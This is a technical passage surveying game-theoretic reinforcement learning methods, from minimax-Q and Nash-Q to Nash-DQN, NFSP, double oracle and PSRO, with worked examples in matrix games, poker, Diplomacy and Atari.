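Suppose a transition in a two-player zero-sum game ends in a state where the row player has these Q-values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player chooses row 1 with probability p, it earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. The opponent will pick whichever column is worse for the row player, so the best p makes the two payoffs equal. That gives p = 0.4 and a value of 0.2. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the previous joint action is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

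Taking the ordinary maximum over the entries would pass back 2, for a target of 1.8, but the state is worth that much only if the opponent cooperates by choosing column 1. An independent learner observes only its own actions and averages over the opponent's. Against an opponent who picks columns at random, row 1 earns 0.5 on average and row 2 earns 0, so the learner passes back 0.5. This value rises to 1 if the opponent switches permanently to column 2, and it equals 0.2 only when the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy.

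Solving the table also deals with stale replay data. Each stored transition records both players' actions, so the opponent's earlier policy affects which joint actions appear in the replay memory but not the correct value of each one.

### From Shapley to Nash-Q

Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 for games with known rules, in the value iteration method described earlier for zero-sum Markov games. The method's errors shrink with every sweep because discounting reduces the errors in each matrix game's entries, and the value of a zero-sum matrix game can't change by more than the largest change in its entries. If no entry changes by more than d, the row player's old strategy still guarantees at least the old value minus d, and the column player's old strategy still holds the row player to at most the old value plus d.

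Garrido-Merchán works through a game with two states that alternate regardless of what the players do. The first state is matching pennies, worth 0, and the second is a matrix game worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the state values satisfy V₁ = 0.9 V₂ and V₂ = 1 + 0.9 V₁, so V₁ ≈ 4.74 and V₂ ≈ 5.26.

Minimax-Q, which Littman proposed in 1994, replaces the known rules with samples:

Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ val Q(s′) − Q(s, a, b) ]

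Here a and b are the two players' actions, and val Q(s′) is the equilibrium value of the table at s′, found by linear programming. Littman trained four players for a small grid version of soccer, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, then stopped their learning and trained challengers against each. Littman's later *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* describes the results as showing advantages for minimax-Q over standard Q-learning. The 1994 paper did not prove that minimax-Q converges, but Csaba Szepesvári and Littman proved it in 1999.

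Nash-Q extends the method to general-sum games. In these games, one player's payoffs don't determine the other's, so each agent needs a Q-table for every player and must observe everyone's rewards. In the version in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (2021), an agent finds a mixed equilibrium of the game defined by the two tables at the next state and uses it to update both tables. The step size for a joint action in a given state is one divided by the number of times the agents have tried that action there.

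Convergence is much harder to guarantee in general-sum games than in zero-sum games. Suppose a player chooses between two actions. The first is worth 3 to that player and 0 to the other player, and the second is worth 2.99 and 10. If the estimate of 2.99 rises by 0.02, the choice flips and the other player's value jumps from 0 to 10. Small errors can therefore grow from one update to the next.

The convergence theorem for Nash-Q rules this out by assuming that either every matrix game that arises during learning has an equilibrium that is the best outcome for all players, or every one has an equilibrium at which each player would benefit if the other deviated. Garrido-Merchán points out that nobody can check this assumption in advance and that it practically limits the theorem to cooperative and zero-sum games. The original 1998 proof also had a gap. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent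 Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to its main lemma and stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

The convergence conditions may be stricter than necessary, since Nash-Q always converged in the grid game mentioned earlier, which violates them. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) also reports results for a second grid game that violates them and has three sets of equilibrium Q-values, where learning sometimes failed to converge. In both games, Nash-Q agents were more likely than ordinary Q-learners to reach a jointly optimal path.

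### Nash-DQN

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, combined this update with a deep Q-network for two-player zero-sum Markov games. Their network takes a state and produces one value for each pair of actions. Training repeats five steps:

1. With probability ε, both players act at random. Otherwise, a solver finds an equilibrium of the table Q(s, ·, ·), and each player draws an action from its part of that equilibrium.
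2. The transition (s, a, b, r, s′) goes into the replay memory.
3. For each transition in a random batch, the solver finds an equilibrium (μ, ν) of the target network's table at s′. The target is y = r + γ Σ μ(a′) ν(b′) Q(s′, a′, b′), or just r if the game is over.
4. Gradient descent reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a, b) and y.
5. At fixed intervals, the target network becomes a copy of the current one.

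Only steps 1 and 3 differ in kind from an ordinary DQN. They require a lot of computation because a batch of 32 transitions means solving 32 games, where a DQN would compute 32 maxima. A trained agent also needs the solver for every move it plays, since the network stores values rather than a strategy. Ding and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation.

Their second algorithm, Nash-DQN with exploiter, changes how the players gather experience. The main agent still plays its equilibrium strategy μ, but a second network learns the values of a best response to it, using the target

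r + γ minimum over b′ of Σ μ(a′) Q̃(s′, a′, b′)

where Q̃ is the second network's own estimate. The opponent follows this network, which should steer play towards situations that the main agent handles badly.

Both algorithms provably find an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions if they use tables instead of neural networks and explore by favouring rarely tried actions. The theorem does not cover neural networks or epsilon-greedy exploration, so the evidence for the deep versions is experimental.

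Ding and colleagues first used randomly generated games small enough to solve exactly, and trained a DQN to exploit each finished agent. In the larger game, with six states and six actions per player, perfect play loses 0.13 to a best-responding opponent. The exploiting DQN won 0.14 against Nash-DQN and 0.51 to 1.37 against agents from four earlier methods. Those methods all train best responses to past or current opponents. In the smaller game, where perfect play loses 0.29, the exploiting DQN won 0.39 against Nash-DQN, only slightly less than the 0.43 it won against the best of the others.

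They then ran the same test on five Atari games and a volleyball game, each cut off after 300 steps. The numbers are the exploiting DQN's rewards, so lower numbers are better for the agent being tested.

| Game | Best of four earlier methods | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 27.63 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 2.61 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
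| Pong | 3.59 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 2.87 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Nash-DQN did best in every game except volleyball, where all the methods came close to zero. In Boxing, plain self-play sometimes produced a boxer that hid in a corner, while the Nash-DQN boxers moved in and fought. The exploiting DQN scored heavily against the hiding boxer once it learned to reach the corner.

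The negative numbers can't be true exploitabilities, because these games are symmetric and a best response can earn at least 0 by copying the agent's strategy. A DQN that lost by 75 points in Boxing had failed to learn a good response, so the agent's true exploitability is unknown. The table also shows only the best of five training runs for each method. When Ding and colleagues trained exploiting DQNs for five times as long, the agents remained hard to beat in most games, but not in Double Dunk.

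### Games with continuous actions

A table needs a finite list of actions, which doesn't suit a trader who can buy any quantity. Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal (2019), in *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria*, avoid both the table and the solver by restricting the shape of the Q-function. With two players who each choose one number, u₁ and u₂, the first player's Q-value has the form

Q₁ = V₁ − p(u₁ − μ₁)² − 2q(u₁ − μ₁)(u₂ − μ₂) − k(u₂ − μ₂)² + c(u₂ − μ₂)

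Neural networks produce V₁, μ₁, μ₂ and the coefficients from the current state, with p always positive. If the second player chooses μ₂, the first player's Q-value reduces to V₁ − p(u₁ − μ₁)², so the first player's best choice is μ₁, which gives a value of V₁. The second player's Q-value has the same form, so (μ₁, μ₂) is an equilibrium by construction. The first player's target is therefore r + γV₁(x′), where x′ is the next state.

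The method, also named Nash-DQN, works for general-sum games and many players. If the players are interchangeable, the coefficient matrices shrink by a factor of about the square of the number of players. But the method assumes that each player's reward is concave in that player's own action and that the equilibrium is unique. The equilibrium is also deterministic, so the method can't represent strategies that require bluffing.

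Such assumptions are more plausible in markets than in card games. Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets*, apply the method to a model of Canada's carbon market, where firms that exceed an emission limit pay a penalty unless they generate or buy offset credits. An earlier study using classical numerical methods covered only two firms. Welsh et al. report significant savings for firms that follow the learned strategies, but this doesn't rule out that a firm could save more by deviating.

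### Diplomacy and the choice between equilibria

In the board game Diplomacy, players write orders for all their units at once, which often gives a player more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents DORA, an agent for the version without negotiation. Because the rules are known and moves have no random element, the value of a joint action is the value of the position it leads to, so DORA only needs to learn the value of each board position.

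A second network proposes a short list of actions for each player, and an iterative solver approximates an equilibrium among them. DORA then looks for better replies by changing the orders of neighbouring units in the most promising actions. It adds any improvement to the list and solves again. The resulting equilibrium provides the training target for both networks. In tests on a two-player variant, this search raised the agent's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, whereas searching among random legal orders raised it only to 956.

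In that variant, France versus Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an opponent specifically to beat the finished agent, and it won 90.5% of its games, which shows that DORA was still far from equilibrium.

The full game has seven players, so an agent that plays as well as its opponents should score about 14.3%. Here Bakhtin and colleagues mixed agents from different sources:

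| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot, trained on human games | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Version of the method that starts from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

Agents from two runs of the same algorithm played badly together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria. A supporting order in Diplomacy has to match the ally's move exactly, so a population can settle on either of two conventions, and an outsider who follows the other one fails. Bakhtin and colleagues did not measure exploitability with seven players, so these conventions may not have been equilibria. The results do show that solving for an equilibrium in every position doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents learn.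 Within a run, a single program computes the equilibrium for everyone, but separate Nash-Q agents would need to agree beforehand on a rule for selecting one.

### More players in a bidding game

The number of joint actions multiplies with every added player, and outside the zero-sum case the solver's problem is PPAD-hard. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *DNQ*, measured the computational burden in a game with five rounds of simultaneous bidding. Each agent starts with a random budget, the highest bidder wins the round and pays the bid, and each win is worth 1.

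With four agents and bids from 0 to 15, a full payoff table has 4 × 16⁴ = 262,144 entries for every state. Xie and colleagues compared this with a pairwise approximation that treats each pair of agents as playing a separate zero-sum game and averages each agent's equilibrium strategies. The tables for the six pairs have only 1,536 entries in total. The exact version took about 20 hours for 87 rounds of training, while the pairwise version completed 200 rounds in about 40 minutes, roughly 70 times as fast per round.

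Speed is the firmest result, because neither version's target is guaranteed to be an equilibrium of the whole game. One version averages pairwise equilibria, and the result may not be an equilibrium. The exact version considers only deterministic equilibria and also averages them when it finds several. At the crossing with two drivers, averaging "first goes, second waits" with its opposite would have each driver go half the time, and each would lose 2.25 on average. Both versions also fit their payoffs to the current round's reward, leaving out the value of money saved for later rounds. Xie and colleagues judged the agents by prediction error, training time, the randomness of their bids and the share of budget spent, none of which measures how much an agent could gain by deviating.

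### Hidden information

The bidding agents also can't see each other's remaining budgets. The solver uses these budgets, so it computes a different equilibrium for each combination. An agent that can't tell the combinations apart learns a blend of these equilibria, which may not be an equilibrium of the game the agents are playing.

Hidden information undermines this approach, even in two-player zero-sum games, because a decision can no longer be solved as a self-contained matrix game. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. At equilibrium, folding and calling are both worth −1, so any mixture of the two is optimal according to the Q-values at that information state. But the player must call exactly one time in three, as explained earlier, because any other frequency would let the first player gain at other information states. Minimax-Q and the Nash-DQN of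 Ding and colleagues therefore require both players to see the full state.

### Two games with the same Q-values

In general-sum games, Q-values can be insufficient even when no information is hidden. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) proved this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* using two-player, two-state games with a discount factor of ¾. The first player controls state 1 and the second controls state 2, and each can keep play in their own state or send it to the other.

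Game A in the table below is their example. No pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium, even though the players take turns and see everything. If the first player always sends, the second prefers to send. The first then prefers to keep, so the second prefers to keep too. But if the second keeps, the first prefers to send again.

The only stationary equilibrium is mixed. The first player earns 1 + ¾ + (¾)² + … = 4 by keeping forever, so they will mix only if sending is also worth 4. Sending gives no immediate reward, so state 2 must be worth 4 ÷ ¾ = 5⅓ to them. If the second player sends with probability q, that value is 7 − 4q, so q must be 5/12. The same calculation for the second player shows that the first must send with probability 2/3.

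Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every such game has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium. Adding ¼ to four of the rewards in game A produces such a counterpart, game B. Each pair gives the first player's amount, then the second's.

| Action | Rewards in game A | Rewards in game B | Q-values in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player keeps | 1, 0 | 1, ¼ | 4, 4 |
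| First player sends | 0, 3 | ¼, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Second player keeps | 3, 1 | 3¼, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Second player sends | 0, 0 | 0, ¼ | 3, 4 |

In game B's only stationary equilibrium, both players send with probability ½. A rule that computes strategies from Q-values alone must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong in at least one. The player in control is always indifferent because keeping and sending are both worth 4, so the Q-values allow any probability of sending. The other player is not indifferent. In state 2, for example, the first player gets 7 if the second keeps and 3 if the second sends.

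State values would determine the missing probabilities, since 7 − 4q = 5⅓ has only one solution. Zinkevich and colleagues mention storing both kinds of value as a possible fix. But a learning algorithm would still have to find the right state values, and the same researchers proved that value iteration on game A, starting from zero, never converges to them under any equilibrium selection rule.

### Cyclic equilibria

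Value iteration on game A does settle into a repeating pattern. Starting from zero, the choices eventually repeat every five sweeps. Each sweep treats the previous one as the future, so the players follow the pattern in reverse order:

| Step | First player, if in state 1 | Second player, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | send |
| 4 | send | send |
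| 5 | send | keep |

After step 5 they return to step 1. Neither player can gain by deviating at any step, so this cycle is an equilibrium, but the players need a shared clock to follow it. Zinkevich and colleagues call it a cyclic equilibrium and proved that value iteration finds one in every game of this two-state type. In their tests on random games, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 steps 99.99% of the time when players took turns, and found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time when they moved simultaneously. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the selection rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium.

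Value iteration can still find a cyclic equilibrium, but agents can play it only if they store the whole sequence of strategies and agree on the current step. If the players of game A instead use the last Q-values forever, each plays a deterministic stationary strategy, and game A has no equilibrium in such strategies.

Two-player zero-sum Markov games avoid the problem because a tie for one player is also a tie for the other, so the state has the same value however a player breaks the tie. More generally, all equilibria of a zero-sum matrix game have the same value. The correct Q-values therefore determine the value of every state, and playing any equilibrium of each state's table is an equilibrium of the whole game. Games in which all players share one reward avoid the problem for the same reason, provided that the players agree on which of the best joint actions to take.

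## Deep Q-networks as best-response learners

Solving a matrix game inside every update fails in poker, because the right mixture at one information state depends on play at others. Using a DQN only to learn a best response to fixed opponents avoids this problem. This is the single-agent task that Q-learning was designed for. A separate procedure must then combine many best responses into an equilibrium, supplying the mixed strategies that a greedy network can't produce.

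Repeatedly learning a best response to the opponent's latest strategy can cycle forever, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. According to Heinrich and Silver, this procedure reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, but generally not in games with hidden information. Two better procedures are fictitious play, which responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies, and double oracle, which responds to the opponent's equilibrium strategy in the game restricted to the strategies found so far.

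### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In each round, both players choose a best response to the average of the opponent's play so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the one before (Wang, 2025, *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*).

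After nine rounds, each player's average strategy is rock 1/9, paper 3/9 and scissors 5/9. Against this average, rock and scissors each earn 2/9 and paper loses 4/9, so exploitability is 2/9, or about 0.22. It falls to 0.022 after 900 rounds and to 0.0022 after 90,000, although only the average strategy improves, as with the replicator dynamics.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, the rate in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which exploitability shrinks only like t^(−1/3), even without ties after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructs,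 for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with the rate t^(−1/k), with a proof checked in Lean. The game for k = 4 has 20 actions per player, and reducing exploitability tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Therefore no single power of t bounds the speed of fictitious play in all games, though these games were built to be slow.

### Averaging strategies in a sequential game

Averaging the probabilities of several strategies gives their average strategy in a matrix game, but not in a sequential game. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has computed ten best responses. Eight always bet the queen, so they never use their plan to fold it after checking and facing a bet. The other two check the queen and call if the second player bets.

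A player who picks one of the ten strategies at random before each hand checks the queen 20% of the time. If the player has checked and now faces a bet, the chosen strategy must be one of the two that check, and both of those always call. Averaging the ten strategies equally at this information state would make the player call only 20% of the time.

The correct average weights each strategy by the probability that the player's own actions lead to the information state:

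σ(s, a) = Σ λₖ xₖ(s) πₖ(s, a) / Σ λₖ xₖ(s)

Here πₖ is the kth strategy, λₖ is its share of the average, and xₖ(s) is its sequence-form weight for the player's earlier actions on the way to s. In the example, xₖ(s) is 0 for the eight strategies that bet and 1 for the two that check.

An agent can approximate this average without calculating weights. It plays whole hands with its past best responses and records its actions. A strategy that never reaches an information state leaves no records there, so the recorded actions have roughly the right proportions. A neural network trained to predict the recorded actions then learns the average strategy. The proportions at an information state are exact only if the opponents' play leads there equally often throughout, which is one reason to have the opponents change slowly.

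### Neural Fictitious Self-Play

Heinrich and Silver turned this idea into Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP). Each agent has two networks. A DQN learns a best response to the other agents, and an average-strategy network learns to imitate the DQN's past behaviour. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Before each hand, each agent chooses which network to use for the whole hand. With probability η = 0.1 it follows the DQN, including some random exploration. Otherwise it draws its actions from the average-strategy network.
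2. The agent stores every transition in the DQN's replay memory, which overwrites the oldest entries when it is full.
3. If the agent is following the DQN, it also stores each information state and the action it took there in a second memory.
4. The DQN trains on random batches from the replay memory, using a target network as usual.
5. The average-strategy network trains on random batches from the second memory, raising the probability of the recorded actions.

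Training is meant to produce the average-strategy network. This network gives a probability for each action, so it can represent the mixed strategies that poker requires.

The second memory uses reservoir sampling. Once a memory with room for N items is full, the nth item to arrive replaces a random stored item with probability N/n. With room for 2 million items, the 20-millionth item is stored with probability 0.1. This rule makes every item seen so far equally likely to be in the memory, so early best responses count as much as recent ones, as fictitious play requires.

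The number η, called the anticipatory parameter, balances the training requirements of the two networks. If every agent always played its average strategy, the DQNs could still learn best responses, but no agent would generate examples of those responses to train its average-strategy network. If every agent always followed its DQN, the opponents would change too quickly.

The mixture also has a theoretical motivation. In a 2005 variant of fictitious play by Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan, players respond to a short-term forecast of the opponent's average strategy, which can make play more stable near an equilibrium. The average is always moving towards the current best response, so a simple forecast is (1 − η) times the average plus η times the best response, which is the mixture NFSP agents play.

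NFSP also reduces the problem of stale replay. An opponent plays its average strategy in nine hands out of ten, and that average changes ever more slowly because each new best response makes up a smaller share of it. Old transitions therefore still closely reflect how opponents play now.

### The Leduc poker experiment

Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP on Leduc poker, which has a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. A shared card is revealed between the two betting rounds, and each round allows at most two raises.

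The networks received 30 numbers that encoded the cards and the betting, with no hand-designed measure of a hand's strength. Heinrich and Silver tuned the settings by hand for networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, then used the same settings for other sizes:

| Setting | DQN | Average-strategy network |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Updates per 128 steps of play | 2 | 2 |
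| Batch size | 128 | 128 |

The target network was refreshed every 300 updates, and ε started at 0.06 and decayed towards zero.

NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, so best-responding opponents would win an average of 0.06 chips per hand. A version of fictitious play that traverses the whole game tree and computes exact best responses typically needs about 1,000 iterations to do as well. Larger networks gave better results.

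Three ablations tested parts of the method. When the second memory kept only recent behaviour instead of using a reservoir, learning diverged. With η = 0.5 instead of 0.1, exploitability levelled off at a higher value. A reservoir that favoured recent behaviour made the results noisy.

Heinrich and Silver also tested plain DQN by setting η = 1, so that the agents always followed their DQNs. The average-strategy network still recorded each agent's average behaviour but no longer influenced play. They tried all twelve combinations of three learning rates, two exploration levels and two kinds of replay memory, then compared the best with NFSP. The DQN's greedy strategy was highly exploitable, as expected of a deterministic strategy in poker, and its average strategy did not approach an equilibrium either.

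The failure of the average strategy is more surprising. One of the two replay memories was a reservoir of 2 million transitions, so the DQN trained on a sample of its opponents' whole history, much as a player in fictitious play does. Heinrich and Silver attribute the failure to the data, because agents that always follow greedy strategies generate experience that is highly correlated over time and covers few situations. NFSP agents mostly play slowly changing mixed strategies, so their training data is broader and more stable. The poor result with η = 0.5 fits this explanation, though Heinrich and Silver also suggest that this value was too high to meet the stability conditions of Shamma and Arslan's method. No experiment varied only the breadth of the data.

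Heinrich and Silver also tested how imperfect best responses affect fictitious play. They ran the exact version on the full game tree, but at each step of the best-response calculation they used, with a fixed probability, the value of a random action instead of the best one. Exploitability was higher with more noise but kept falling at every noise level they tried. This is encouraging for a method that relies on a DQN, although random noise is a milder problem than a network that consistently undervalues the same good reply.

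### Limit Texas Hold'em

Heinrich and Silver then applied NFSP to two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. They used networks with four hidden layers and memories of 600,000 and 30 million items, and tried nine configurations. The game is too large for a simple exploitability calculation, so they played the agent against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The results are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand.

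| Opponent | NFSP's win rate |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

NFSP lost to all three by small margins, similar to those among the top half of the programs in the competition. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale, and expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. The competition programs used expert knowledge of poker to simplify the game, while NFSP started from the raw cards and bets.

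These results came from a deterministic version of the agent, which always took the action to which its average-strategy network gave the highest probability. During training, this version lost about 20 per hand to SmooCT, compared with about 50 for the mixed strategy. A deterministic poker strategy should be easier to exploit, so the win rates are weak evidence about how close NFSP came to equilibrium.

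### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past best response the same weight, including early ones that turned out to be bad. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game. In this game, each player has a list of strategies, and a table gives the payoff for every pair. In each round, the algorithm finds an equilibrium of the small game, computes each player's best response to it among all strategies in the full game, and adds these responses to the lists. It stops when neither player can gain by deviating.

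Here is the algorithm on rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock:

| Round | Strategies in the table | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any action | 0 |

In round 2, both players always play paper because it beats rock and ties with itself. In round 3, the table contains the whole game, so double oracle finds the exact equilibrium, which fictitious play only approaches. But double oracle had to list every strategy to find it. It saves work only if a game has an equilibrium that uses a small fraction of the possible strategies.

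In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues extended double oracle to large games with Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). The strategies in the table are trained agents, and the payoffs are averages over simulated games. Deep reinforcement learning approximates the best response instead of computing it exactly. To train a new agent, PSRO draws an opponent from the current mixture at the start of each game and keeps it for the whole game. The opponents and the mixture don't change during a round, so the environment is stationary and the experience in a DQN's replay memory stays valid.

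PSRO also allows different ways of choosing the mixture, known as meta-strategy solvers. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest agent gives the iterated best response that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. An exact equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, but it often gives some agents zero weight. A new agent then never trains against them and may play badly against similar opponents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore required their solvers to give every agent a minimum probability.

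Lanctot et al. (2017) found that PSRO's exploitability on Leduc poker fell faster than NFSP's at first, but NFSP's ended lower. They suggest that NFSP can learn accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO chooses one agent at the start of a hand and follows it throughout. PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents, perhaps because its agents had trained specifically to exploit opponents' flaws. In the laser tag games, a parallel version of PSRO reduced the share of reward lost when playing with unfamiliar partners from 34–72% to 6–15%.

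### How many rounds double oracle needs

Double oracle always finishes in a finite game, because each round before the last adds at least one new strategy. But *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that it can take exponentially many rounds. In the paper's main example, two players each choose a number. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number allowed.

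Each player chooses a number one binary digit at a time without seeing the other's choices, so 20 digits allow about a million numbers in a game with only a few dozen states. Beating the opponent by exactly one gives the highest payoff. If both players start from 0, the best response is therefore 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and double oracle takes about a million rounds. Starting from random numbers, it still takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. Ties don't cause this, because the equilibrium of the table and the best responses are unique in every round.

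The evidence is weaker for game trees such as poker. Zhang and Sandholm give a zero-sum example in which chance picks one of k simple matrix games. With k = 20, after half a million rounds of double oracle, one player can still gain 0.1 by deviating, but only if the starting strategies are unfavourable and every tie is broken in the worst possible way. The example no longer works if the algorithm ignores best responses that bring no real gain. Zhang and Sandholm also note that in practice double oracle often produces strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate.

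The choice of mixture can speed up PSRO. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of PSRO's solver, kept the versions that worked best, and then simplified the result by hand. The simplified solver gives more weight to agents whose payoffs have been above the average of all agents in the list. It ranked among the top three solvers after 100 rounds on all 18 games, including the four used to guide the search. These tests used exact best responses on games with fewer than 350,000 information states, so they don't show how well the solver works with a DQN, whose best responses contain errors.

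### Stopping early

In large games, researchers usually have to stop PSRO before it converges, and its latest mixture may be worse than an earlier one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C. If both players start with A, each could gain 1 by switching to B. Double oracle adds B, and in the equilibrium of the new table, both players always play B. Each player could now gain 2 by switching to C, so the first round of learning made the strategies more exploitable.

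The table does not include C, so its equilibrium does not account for that threat. McAleer and colleagues instead choose each player's mixture against an opponent who may use any strategy in the full game. With A and B available, the best mixture plays A two thirds of the time and B one third. An opponent can then gain at most 2/3, less than at the start. Adding strategies to a player's list cannot worsen the best such mixture, so exploitability never rises from one round to the next.

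The exact version requires solving a game in which one player can use any possible strategy, which takes too much computation for large games. Anytime PSRO approximates it by adjusting the mixture while a new agent is still learning to exploit it. The guarantee no longer holds because the learning agent may miss the best reply, but exploitability tended not to rise in the experiments. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends the method by adding a second new strategy in each round, which improved results according to *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024).

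### Mixing at every decision

PSRO can also be slow because it mixes whole agents, so a useful combination of one agent's opening and another's endgame requires a new agent. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which the first player picks one of two copies of rock-paper-scissors, then both players see the choice and play that copy. The second player has nine pure strategies because each strategy specifies a move for both copies. In 122 of 150 trials, PSRO with exact best responses added all nine to the table. With ten copies, the second player would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies.

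Extensive-Form Double Oracle (XDO), an alternative to PSRO, lets players switch between agents at every information state. Its restricted game includes an action at an information state only if some agent on the list would take it there. Every round except the last must add an action somewhere, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of information states, while PSRO's corresponding bound grows exponentially.

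In each round of NXDO, the neural version, Double DQN or a policy-gradient method learns a best response. NFSP, which contains its own DQN, then solves the restricted game, where each action chooses which agent on the list makes the next move. NXDO beat both PSRO and NFSP on a version of Leduc poker with several copies of every action, and on a game with continuous actions. Both games suit a method that starts with few actions and adds only useful ones. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that solving the original game directly would be faster if an equilibrium needs most of the available actions.

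Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less computation. XDO solves each restricted game more accurately than the last, and *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) shows that the total number of samples can therefore grow exponentially with the number of information states. The paper's Periodic Double Oracle reduces this to polynomial growth, and it converged much faster than earlier double oracle methods on several poker and board games.

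### The cost and accuracy of each best response

Even when PSRO needs few rounds, each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every player. A new agent that starts from scratch has to relearn the basics of the game before it can find a weakness in its opponents. Filling in the table takes more computation. With three players and 50 agents each, the table has 50³ = 125,000 entries, and each entry requires many simulated games.

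Bighashdel and colleagues describe several ways to reduce these computational demands. Pipeline PSRO trains many agents at once, each against the mixture of those below it in a hierarchy. NeuPL stores all the agents in one shared network, so that new agents can reuse existing skills. Mixed-Oracles suits DQNs particularly well. It learns a separate set of Q-values against each individual opponent and averages them according to the mixture, instead of training against every new mixture. In a sequential game this is only an approximation, because each set of Q-values is calculated as if later moves will be right for one particular opponent, but the agent may not yet know which opponent it faces.

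NFSP keeps training the same DQN while the opponents' average strategies slowly change, so it avoids starting over. But the DQN may never reach the exact best response to the current average strategies.

PSRO's stopping rule is especially sensitive to errors in the best response. PSRO is supposed to stop when no player can gain by deviating, but a DQN can miss a profitable deviation. The final mixture may then look like an equilibrium only because the learner was too weak to exploit it. Bighashdel and colleagues call such a result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, a term from 2019 that means only that the learner found no better response with the available computation. PSRO still converges in finite games if the learner has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists, but nobody can check this condition in a large game.

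These drawbacks are harder to justify because simpler methods do not clearly do worse. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) found that neither NFSP nor PSRO outperformed well-tuned policy-gradient self-play.

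## Whether well-tuned ordinary self-play does as well

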